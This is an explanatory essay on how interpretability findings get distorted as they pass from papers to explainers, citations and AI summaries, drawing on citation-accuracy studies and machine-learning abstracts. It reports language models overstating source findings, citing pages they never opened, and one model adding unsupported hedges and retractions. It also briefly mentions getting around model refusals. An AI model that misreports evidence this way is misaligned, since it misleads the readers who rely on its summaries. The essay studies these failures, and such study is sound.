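# How interpretability claims change between research papers and the courses, explainers and notebooks that teach them

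## What interpretability papers claim and who retells them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the internal computations that produce a neural network's outputs. Most current work is on language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers publish their results in long technical papers, but many newcomers first meet them in a glossary, coding course, video or notebook (a document that mixes text with code the reader can run). An explainer is any secondary text, video, course or notebook made to teach a research result.

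Claim drift is a change in what people say a finding shows as they retell it. For example, an explainer might leave out a paper's hedge (a word such as "may" or "suggests" that limits a claim's certainty) or present a result about two small models as a fact about language models in general. The retold claim can be stronger, broader, weaker or just different. Recognising claim drift takes a rough idea of what interpretability researchers measure and what they do to a model to measure it.

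### Inside a transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It consists of a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to study in detail, has twelve. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that every component adds its output to one running total. Researchers can therefore split a model's computation into the contributions of single components, which allows them to make claims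 about individual heads.

Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, illustrates attention with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a good model continues with "Paris". When an attention head processes the last word, "in", it computes a score for each word so far, including "in" itself. Suppose the score is 4 for "Tower" and 0 for each of the other four words. The head raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 54.6 for "Tower" and 1 for each of the others, and divides each result by the total, 58.6. This gives the attention weights, which sum to one and set how much the head draws on each position. They are about 0.93 for "Tower" and 0.02 for every other word. Researchers would say that the head attends to "Tower". Most of what arrives at "in" is then whatever earlier layers stored at "Tower", perhaps including the tower's location.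 What the head takes from each position depends on a separate set of learned numbers.

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The average loss usually falls smoothly over training. A phase change is a sudden improvement in some ability during training. Nanda's examples include the appearance of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and grokking, where a model starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data.

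In-context learning means that a model predicts better by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the term has two meanings in the literature. Many people mean that a model can pick up a task, such as translation, from a few worked examples in the prompt. Others mean, more generally, that the loss is lower late in a long text than early in it, because the model has more to go on. Olsson and colleagues use the general meaning and concede that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

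A circuit is a part of the network, such as a few heads and the connections between them, whose components jointly produce some behaviour. One way to find a circuit is ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output to see what the model loses. Some researchers set the output to zero, others to its average, and others to its value on a random different input, and this choice can change the result. Nanda notes that if an output always lies between 100 and 102, setting it to zero may break everything, whatever the component was for. In GPT-2 Small, when researchers ablate a head that copies names, a head in a later layer changes its behaviour in a way that compensates, so a small drop in performance does not prove that the ablated head had no role.

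Activation patching means copying an activation (one of the intermediate values a model computes) from one run into another to test its effect on the output. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on "The Colosseum is in", and during the second run overwrites one activation with its value from the first. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information relevant to the tower's location.

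### The chain of retelling

Authors are usually the first to retell a paper, when they announce it in a thread or a blog post. Other researchers use these announcements to decide whether to read the paper. Glossaries help people who have already started reading and are stuck on the vocabulary. Nanda also intended his as an overview that beginners could read from the start, because the papers were "not designed to be an introduction to the field as a whole".

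Courses and notebooks are for people who want to do the research themselves. In ARENA, a set of coding tutorials, learners build a small transformer from scratch. Nanda's glossary refers readers to demonstration notebooks where they can run ablation or patching on a real model. Surveys suit researchers from a neighbouring field who want the whole literature in one place. These forms overlap a good deal. For example, Barez and colleagues released notebooks with their survey that reproduce key findings from the methods they cover.

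Videos and podcasts reach people who prefer listening to reading. In an episode of the interview podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda discussed three interpretability papers with the host, Daniel Filan, and a transcript was published with the recording. Machine-written summaries are the newest form and take only seconds to produce. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) reports that most of the ten chatbots tested stated results more broadly than the original texts did, even when explicitly asked to be accurate.

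Claims don't always pass from one source to the next in order. A course may draw on a glossary instead of the paper, and a chatbot may draw on all of them. The same few people also contribute to several of these sources. Nanda, for example, co-wrote the paper by Olsson and colleagues, wrote the glossary, was the guest on the podcast and made video walkthroughs of the papers. Someone this involved in the research knows its caveats well, but his readers have less reason to check his account against the papers.

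### The case for explainers

Chris Olah, one of Olsson's co-authors, made the best-known argument for this kind of work five years earlier. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) compare a research field to a mountain. Each generation adds stones to the top, nobody builds stairs, and everyone comes to see the climb as a rite of passage. They call the missing stairs research debt, after the technical debt that programmers build up when they write code fast and badly. LessWrong's page on *distillation and pedagogy* quotes their list of its forms: poor exposition, unpolished ideas, bad notation, and noise from too many papers.

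The argument is that an author explains an idea once, while every reader has to work to understand it. If each of N researchers spends an effort *a* on explaining and an effort *b* on understanding each colleague, the effort per person grows roughly as *a* + *b*N. In a large group, most of that effort goes into understanding. People then specialise to reduce it, and the field fragments. A little more work by the author would save a great deal of effort in total. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours.

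Olah and Carter conclude that distillation, their word for making research easy to understand, is itself a research contribution and deserves jobs and credit. They support this with experience and simple arithmetic rather than measurement, but it is hard to dispute after reading a long interpretability paper without preparation. Nanda says he wrote the glossary because of research debt.

Their account also suggests how the problem arises. They say that a good explanation often transforms an idea instead of just polishing it. They think this takes as much understanding as the original discovery, and that a field cannot hand the job to less skilled outsiders. In practice, many explainers are written by people who are still learning. A writer who is free to transform an idea, for readers who want each paper in one sentence, can easily change the claim too.

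### What can change in a claim

At least five parts of a claim can change more or less independently: the assertion itself, its scope, the kind of evidence behind it, its degree of certainty, and the definition of its key term.

The assertion is the relation the claim describes. "This head contributes to the behaviour" and "this head produces the behaviour" are different assertions. The difference matters in practice because, as Barez and colleagues warn, an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

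A claim's scope is the range of models, tasks and data for which researchers showed the result. Careful papers report the evidence separately for different parts of that scope. Olsson and colleagues, for example, grade their evidence separately for small and large models and mark whether it is causal or correlational in each case.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. The paper's running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. On the lowest rung, association, a researcher finds that certain activations predict refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but leaves open whether the layer plays any part in producing it. On the middle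 rung, intervention, the researcher alters the activations and the refusal rate changes. This supports a causal claim, but only under the tested conditions. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that it will hold up against new ways of getting around refusal. The top rung, the counterfactual, concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it wrongly answered.

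When a claim is retold, a change in certainty usually shows in the hedges, but a change in definition is easier to miss because the word stays the same. "Feature", perhaps the most common noun in the field, is one example. For Nanda, a feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code". For Joshi and colleagues, it is a subspace of a model's internal representation, which may or may not mean anything. Barez and colleagues require a structure whose activity both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. "Researchers found a feature for deception" is therefore a much bigger claim under Barez's definition than under Joshi's.

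An invented finding can illustrate each change separately. Suppose a paper defines quotation tracking as putting the closing quotation mark in the right place, and states: "In two small models trained on English news, one attention head gave on average 70 per cent of its weight to the opening quotation mark when the model was about to close the quotation. This suggests that the head may contribute to quotation tracking."

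| Part that changes | The retold sentence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | In two small news models, attention weights suggest that one head may do the quotation tracking. | A contribution has become the whole job. |
| Scope | Attention weights suggest that language models have a head that may contribute to quotation tracking. | Two small models have become all models. |
| Kind of evidence | In two small news models, ablation suggests that one head may contribute to quotation tracking. | Nobody ablated anything; the researchers only read the weights. |
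| Certainty | In two small news models, attention weights show that one head contributes to quotation tracking. | "Suggests" and "may" have gone. |
| Definition | In two small news models, attention weights suggest that one head may help to keep track of who is speaking. | Closing a quotation is a different skill from knowing the speaker. |

All five together produce the sentence "Language models use a quotation head to keep track of who is speaking." By most teaching standards, this is better than the original because it is short and students will remember it, but nothing in the invented paper supports it.

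A retelling can also make a claim weaker than the paper's. If the researchers had ablated the head and seen the models fail, calling the result "a correlation" in an explainer would understate it.

Simplification removes detail without changing the claim. "In two small news models, one head mostly attends to the opening quotation mark just before the model closes a quotation, so it may help with the closing" leaves out the percentage and the technical term, but it is true if the original is. The 70 per cent only describes the finding, whereas "two small models" limits it, and dropping a limit makes a new claim. A practical test is to ask what a reader would then expect. Unlike a reader of the shortened version, someone who had learned about the "quotation head" would expect to find it in any commercial chatbot, and would expect a model without it to mix up who is speaking.

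Explainers often simplify in this harmless way. Barez and colleagues leave a rescaling step, layer normalisation, out of their equations for the transformer, but they say so and explain why the approximation is reasonable. The Eiffel Tower head needs more care because Nanda offers it as something a model *could* contain, to show how attention works. A course that repeated his description word for word, but introduced it as a head that researchers had found, would change the claim even though the mechanism it described was the same.

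## How often retelling changes a finding: studies of citations and summaries

Most measurements of how claims change when they are retold come from medicine, where researchers have been checking citations against their sources since 1985. Citations are easy to check because the sentence that makes a claim also names the paper meant to support it. Explainers often give no source for a particular sentence, which makes them harder to check. The medical studies still show how often trained authors misstate a source when they know that a reviewer might look.

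### How many citations are wrong

In this literature, a quotation is any statement that an author attributes to a source, verbatim or not. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9 per cent were wrong in some way. Some 8.0 per cent of the quotations had a major error, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. One example is a claim that immediate memory span stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, citing sources that never mention the syndrome. A minor error would be writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, and it varies so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent.

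Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had put the figure at 25.4 per cent in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The figure fell because the counting improved. Authors often quote the same reference more than once, and many of the older studies reported only the number of references, so dividing errors by references gave too high a rate. When Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing quotation counts and reanalysed the older studies, they got 17.0 per cent. In *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, Mogull (2017) had found the same problem. The studies he reviewed contained about 0.24 errors per reference, which earlier writers had often multiplied by 100 and reported as a percentage. The true percentage of wrong quotations was 14.5. The familiar "one in four" is therefore so high partly because writers changed what the figure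 measured when they repeated it.

Outside medicine, Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from *Science*, *Nature* and three other prestigious journals and also found that 25 per cent were faulty. But according to Times Higher Education, about half of the faulty citations, 12.9 per cent of the whole sample, were attached to statements that no outside source could support, such as a description of the citing paper's own experiment. Those citations are bad practice but don't change anyone's finding, so only the other 12 per cent or so could be claim drift. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) reports a check of 3,347 citing claims in psychology, which found that about 19 per cent left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research.

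These figures include citations to the wrong paper and probably miss many small changes, so none of them is strictly a rate of claim drift. Under the usual labels, given in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature* (2024), a statement is "partially substantiated" if it contains a minor error that does not defeat its purpose. A checker could easily give that label to a statement that drops a "may" from the original, or not count the omission at all. Baethge and Jergas concede that subtle differences in meaning may not fit a division into right and wrong.

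### A letter and its 608 citations

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. According to Becker's editorial in the *BMJ*, they looked at 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics, and found four cases of addiction. Their conclusion that addiction was rare covered only hospital patients with no history of addiction, a limit that Becker's Hospital Review quotes from the letter.

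In 2017 a Canadian team, Leung and colleagues, traced 608 later citations of the letter. They found, according to The Washington Times (2017), that over 70 per cent of the citing articles used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and that 491 left out that the patients had been in hospital. The setting mattered because doctors later prescribed opioids for months or years to people living at home with chronic pain. Some authors also made the claim sound more certain. CBS News quotes one who described patients without a history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

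Journalists who covered the 2017 analysis also changed its claims. Leung and colleagues wrote that they believed the citation pattern had "contributed" to the opioid crisis by helping to shape a reassuring story. NPR Illinois (2017) quoted that sentence, but had already told its readers that misreadings of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that nearly 40,000 patients had been "given powerful pain drugs", which makes addiction look about a third as common as it was in the original data.

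This case became famous because it is a bad one. Baethge and Jergas left studies of single papers out of their analysis to avoid selection bias, since researchers tend to trace a paper's citations when they already suspect a problem. The letter shows how widely a claim can spread without its scope, but the 81 per cent of authors who left out the hospital setting should not serve as an estimate for other papers.

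### How a belief can grow without new data

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one belief across many papers. Many specialists believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. He drew a network with the papers as points and their 675 citations about the belief as arrows. He called each chain of arrows from paper to paper a citation path, and counted 220,553 paths that supported the belief and 28 that were critical of it.

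The first cause he identified was citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Of the ten papers containing the relevant primary data, four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the others, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Yet 94 per cent of the 214 citations to the ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Dislike of a rival laboratory can't fully explain this, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones. Its members never cited one of those two again, though they cited other primary data on β-amyloid 104 times.

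Amplification is the growth of support for a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Most of it came from review articles. Four reviews by one research group carried 95 per cent of all citation paths, compared with 8 per cent for four papers picked at random. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold.

Greenberg's third term, invention, covers several ways of creating a fact by citing. An author can cite a paper for something it does not contain, change the meaning of what it does contain, or present a hypothesis as a fact. For example, one early paper proposed that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper stated as fact that the deposits come before the other damage, and cited the early paper as support. Greenberg found versions of this claim about timing in 27 papers.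 Of the 37 citations used to support it, nine led to papers with no statement about timing.

The invented quotation head from the previous section could become a fact in the same way:

| Paper | What its author writes | Cites | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One attention head may contribute to quotation tracking. | Nothing | Two small models |
| B | Earlier work points to a quotation head. | A | None |
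| C, a review | Models track quotations with a quotation head. | A and B | None |
| D | It is well known that models rely on a quotation head. | A, B and C | None |

Each author could defend their sentence as a fair summary of the one before. But a reader of paper D sees three references and may take them for three confirmations, when there has been only one experiment. There is one citation path to paper A from B, two from C and four from D, making seven in all, and a fifth paper that cited all four would add another eight. This is why the paths in Greenberg's network could grow so much faster than the citations. The number of paths measures how often people repeated the claim, and is a poor guide to how much evidence there was for it.

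To test how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who supported the belief also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities under a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. He also found citation bias or invention in eight of nine research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. He had asked for 27 proposals but the agency released only nine, which may not be typical.

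Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and a network of citations can't show whether authors chose not to cite the critical papers or had never heard of them. He also had to interpret what each statement meant, though a second investigator checked 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

Other studies have found similar patterns. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that publications concluding that the plastics chemical bisphenol A was harmful were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those that did not. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of surgical studies whose authors cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned the operation received two citations. As with the opioid letter, researchers tend to pick claims they already doubt, so these studies can show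 that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

### The telephone effect

Chen and colleagues used automated methods instead of close reading so that they could cover more papers. They searched about 42 million papers for sentences that report background knowledge and end with a citation to a single source. They then used a classifier to find the sentences in each cited paper that state results or conclusions, which gave them about 13 million pairs of a citing sentence and a cited one. A model trained on human-labelled examples scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Most scores were around 3.5. These scores are upper bounds, because the researchers couldn't tell which sentence the citing author had in mind and so kept the best match in the cited paper.

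Chen and colleagues' score, which they call citation fidelity, is a crude measure of claim drift. One of their examples of high fidelity, with a score of 4.1, involves a finding that music and speech during pregnancy are "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours in children. The citing sentence says they "might prevent" autistic traits, which turns a correlation into a possible cause. Chen and colleagues warn that the score combines several kinds of similarity and does not correspond directly to miscitation.

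Differences in the average across millions of pairs can still be informative, though. Fidelity was higher when authors cited themselves, their own field, recent papers or free-to-read papers. It was also higher in medium-sized teams, and lower when the first author was more senior. Most of this fits the idea that people report a source better when they have read and understood it. Many authors evidently haven't read the papers they cite. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on how misprints spread through physics bibliographies, that authors copied 70 to 90 per cent of their citations from other papers' reference lists.

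The result most relevant to explainers comes from about 50,000 pairs of papers, matched exactly by field and year, in which both papers cited the same claim from the same original paper. One paper in each pair cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediary paper that had cited the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 points lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary. It also tended to be lower when the intermediary had reported the original badly. Chen and colleagues call this the telephone effect, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along.

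The paper's abstract claims to "establish" the effect, but the body says only that intermediaries "may contribute" to low fidelity. The more careful claim is better because a difference of 0.06 on a five-point scale is tiny, and citing authors chose whether to cite an intermediary, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The link between an intermediary's fidelity and that of later papers may also arise because some claims are hard for anyone to restate accurately. But citing an intermediary is only a rough sign of having relied on it. Some authors who cited only the original may have learned about it from a review they didn't mention, which would make the measured effect too small.

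### Summaries written by language models

A chatbot can retell a paper to thousands of people. For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 machine-written summaries of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as "generalised" if it dropped the sample or quantity (as in "parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts had one, after a plain request and after a request not to introduce any inaccuracies.

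| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Some of these changes matter more than others. The measure counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many readers would not notice. In another case, the original study reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's version called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, which omits the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and adds a claim about safety.

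Peters and Chin-Yee also compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the machine summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract gives this as "nearly five times more likely", with the odds ratio in brackets, but odds are not probabilities. If 30 per cent of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68 per cent of the machine summaries did, a little over twice as many. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), a later paper on the same problem, repeats "nearly five times more likely" without the odds ratio and omits that the comparison covered only medical articles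 and three of the ten models.

The models in the table are all well out of date. In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues tested much newer ones on the harder task of writing a research report from many online sources. They call it smoothing when a conclusion is stronger or broader than the cited sources together allow. To measure it, they extract a report's main conclusions and have one AI agent search the cited documents for support while another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. A model then scores each conclusion from 1 to 5, and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27 per cent of the conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. In one of the worst examples, a system wrote that a technique "fundamentally resolves"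 a problem in training models on scattered data, when the sources showed only that it helps.

Models smooth findings partly because they don't read the sources they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 per cent. Luna otherwise worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to match their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet. The documents alone and the instructions alone each had a much smaller effect. Still, the instructions alone helped a little, whereas asking for accuracy had backfired with most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. The two studies used different wording and tasks, so it's hard to say how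 much of the difference in results reflects progress.

The percentages are approximate because a language model did the scoring. Two human raters who scored 73 of the claims gave the same score only 58 per cent of the time. The researchers compared one rater's scores with the model's, and that rater confirmed 62 per cent of the claims the model had flagged. This is too much noise to rank Sol against Luna, but far too little to explain the gap between Sol and Gemini.

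Even a model that reads an abstract carefully may start from an overstated version of the claim. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of the same articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging in machine learning abstracts has fallen by 22.8 per cent since language models came into use.

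Models do much better when the question is narrow. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no distortions or made-up facts in the answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to 75 questions about cancer papers. The models did leave things out, and an omission can change a claim. Most papers that misused the opioid letter, for example, left out that its patients were in hospital.

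The newest OpenAI models can also weaken a claim. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers and asked twelve models to revise them to hold up under peer review. The models saw only the paragraph. GPT-6 Astra softened 38 per cent of the claims and retracted another 7.9 per cent, writing that the claim did not hold or that nobody had shown it. In paragraphs about results, it added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12 per cent of the claims and retracted almost none.

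Two PhD students compared Astra's changes with the full papers. They found that most of the retractions were fair corrections of overstated claims, but that a careful reader would have learned nothing new from most of the extra qualifications. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the effect disappeared. Whether claims become stronger or weaker therefore depends a lot on the request. A model asked for a report on a topic will probably make the claims too strong, but Astra may make them too weak if asked to make a draft safe from criticism.

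### What carries over to machine learning

The studies of language models apply most directly to interpretability. Liao and colleagues used computer science papers, and several of the smoothed claims that Singha Roy and colleagues quote are about machine learning. The citation error rates come from other fields, and there are reasons to expect the rates in machine learning to be higher or lower.

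Some of the conditions associated with high fidelity in the study by Chen and colleagues are common in interpretability. The papers are recent and free to read, and the people who cite them mostly work in the same field. Readers of explainers, however, are often newcomers from other fields, and an explainer is meant to serve as an intermediary between them and the paper. Course authors also have no reviewer to ask where a sentence came from. If trained authors get about one quotation in six wrong under supervision, there is no obvious reason to expect volunteers writing notebooks to do better, although the rate for notebooks can't be inferred from the rate for medical journals.

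Greenberg's terms are easier to apply to interpretability than his method. To measure amplification, he had to separate papers with data from papers without. That was feasible in medicine, where experimental papers and reviews are usually distinct. But interpretability researchers often publish original results as blog posts or web articles, as Olsson and colleagues did with their work on induction heads, and a notebook can be both a lesson and a replication. A citation network for an interpretability claim would miscount the evidence if it treated every blog post as a retelling. It would also miss most retellings, since people who learn a claim from a video or a course may repeat it without citing anything.

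Authors post preprints online before peer review and can revise them later, so a sentence that matched the first version may misstate the third. Anyone checking a citation has to know which version the citing writer read. Revision also lets authors correct the paper itself, instead of relying on readers to find a separate correction.

The papers in Greenberg's network span about fifteen years, and few interpretability claims have had that long to become established. But models change so quickly that a claim's meaning can change without anyone rewording it. In 2022, "large language models" meant systems far weaker than those of 2026, and a student who reads the phrase in an old tutorial will probably think of the current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend summarising results in the past tense. Naming the models and the year would also help in an explainer about neural networks.

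## Overstatement inside the papers: titles, abstracts and causal words

A paper's title and abstract are already retellings of its methods and results. They are meant to condense the paper and attract readers, and some people read nothing else. If an abstract claims more than the rest of the paper supports, someone writing an explainer can copy it accurately and still pass on an overstated claim.

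### Promotional words in abstracts

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted promotional words, which they call sensational language, in the abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They took their categories, such as importance, novelty, scale and rigour, from earlier research on grant applications. The rate rose from 1.10 promotional words per 100 in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. Words about novelty became about 2.2 times as common, and words about scale became three times as common.

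The comparison groups were machine learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, all other papers on arXiv, and biomedical papers in the PubMed database. The rate also rose in the other arXiv papers, but more slowly, so only part of the increase is specific to machine learning. Rangarajan and Krishnan describe this inconsistently. They write "more slowly" in the text but "far more slowly" under the chart. They also report that machine learning clearly diverged from other fields on only three of twelve measures of writing style, but write in the appendix that it did so "in every metric".

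A word count doesn't show whether a method is novel, and "novel" may be accurate more often in a fast-moving field. A word count also misses the many overstated claims that contain no promotional words, such as the invented example from earlier, "Language models use a quotation head to keep track of who is speaking".

Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, tried to separate the boldness of an abstract from the strength of its results. They took 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, another large conference, and extracted only the methods and results. From these, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts for each paper, each in the style of a different character, including an overly cautious statistician and several well-known researchers. GPT-4o then judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the 30. All the abstracts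 for a paper describe the same results, so differences in boldness should come from the wording. They turned these judgements into a score, where an abstract one point higher than another would be judged bolder in about 73 per cent of comparisons. On 69 test pairs, the majority view of people with computer science degrees matched GPT-4o's judgement 88.4 per cent of the time.

Papers with bolder abstracts got more attention but not better reviews. Among papers with similar review ratings from the same year and subfield, each extra point of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and three more news or blog posts. An extra point in the average review rating was associated with about 89 more citations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper, while a wider audience mostly reads abstracts. If explainer writers find papers the same way that wider audience does,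 they will tend to start from those with bolder abstracts.

The average score fell slightly between 2018 and 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. Some of the earlier growth in promotional words at NeurIPS may therefore have reflected stronger results, although the two studies cover different conferences. In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues write that the recent rise is "largely driven by" authors' use of language models. Their main evidence comes from ten groups of papers from 2024 and 2025. The estimated share of machine-written text was 9.0 per cent in the most cautious group and 20.9 per cent in the boldest. Two-thirds of the characters also wrote bolder abstracts than the human authors had, which makes the explanation plausible, but the link between machine-written text and boldness in the papers is still a correlation. At the end of that analysis, Qiu and colleagues write only that the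 rise is "more consistent with" the use of writing tools than with a change in authors' own behaviour. The stronger wording appears in both the abstract and the introduction, so most readers will see it first.

### Comparing a claim with its own evidence

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with the evidence in the same papers. Eight language models picked out the passages, figures and tables relevant to each claim and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). The models scored each claim once from the paper alone and again after seeing each peer review. The reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average.

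James and colleagues then trained a small model to predict the scores. Training raised its agreement with the panel's averages from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 would be perfect, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reached 0.49 without special training. To show how the trained model works, they took a finding about embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences, and worded it in four ways without changing the evidence. When they described the embeddings' movement towards zero as "one of several dynamics", the claim scored 0.1. When they claimed to "formally prove" that the embeddings converge there, it scored 0.85, because the evidence consisted of measurements and plots.

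The small model learned to imitate other models' judgements, which were checked against the scores of only two PhD-level raters on 30 claims. Agreement between the raters and the models was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. James and colleagues also used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall rating, so their scores can't show how common overstatement is in the field. The scores do show which words to look out for, because claims with high scores contained more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely". Adding one of these words can strengthen a claim, as can deleting a "may".

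### The indirect-object circuit

Interpretability researchers can overstate a result without using any of these words, because much of their ordinary vocabulary is causal. Calling a group of heads a circuit means claiming that together they produce a behaviour. In a prominent example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification.

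In the main steps of their explanation, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, S-inhibition heads then reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John", and the name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside it, the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for "Mary" over "John", a measure they call faithfulness.

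The circuit did less well on completeness. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing some of its heads should do about the same damage to the circuit as to the whole model. This held for heads chosen at random. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit fail this test most badly, the results for the circuit and the model differed by up to 87 per cent of the original preference. The faithfulness figure is also 87 per cent, by coincidence, and quoting it alone makes the explanation sound much more complete than it is.

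Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that their tests support their explanation but "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding". The phrase "in the Wild" in their title suggests ordinary text, but they generated their test sentences from 15 templates. The rest of the title, "a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small", gives the task and model exactly. Specifying the model matters because, in a first look at the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found that some of the heads that directly influenced the answer did not attend to the names.

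### When a patch works for the wrong reason

Researchers can patch a whole component or only a direction within it (a particular combination of its units). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can change a model's output exactly as predicted without identifying the mechanism the model normally uses. They illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. Its output is a weighted sum of the values of its three hidden units.

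| | Weight | Run on 1 | Run on 5 | Run on 1, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

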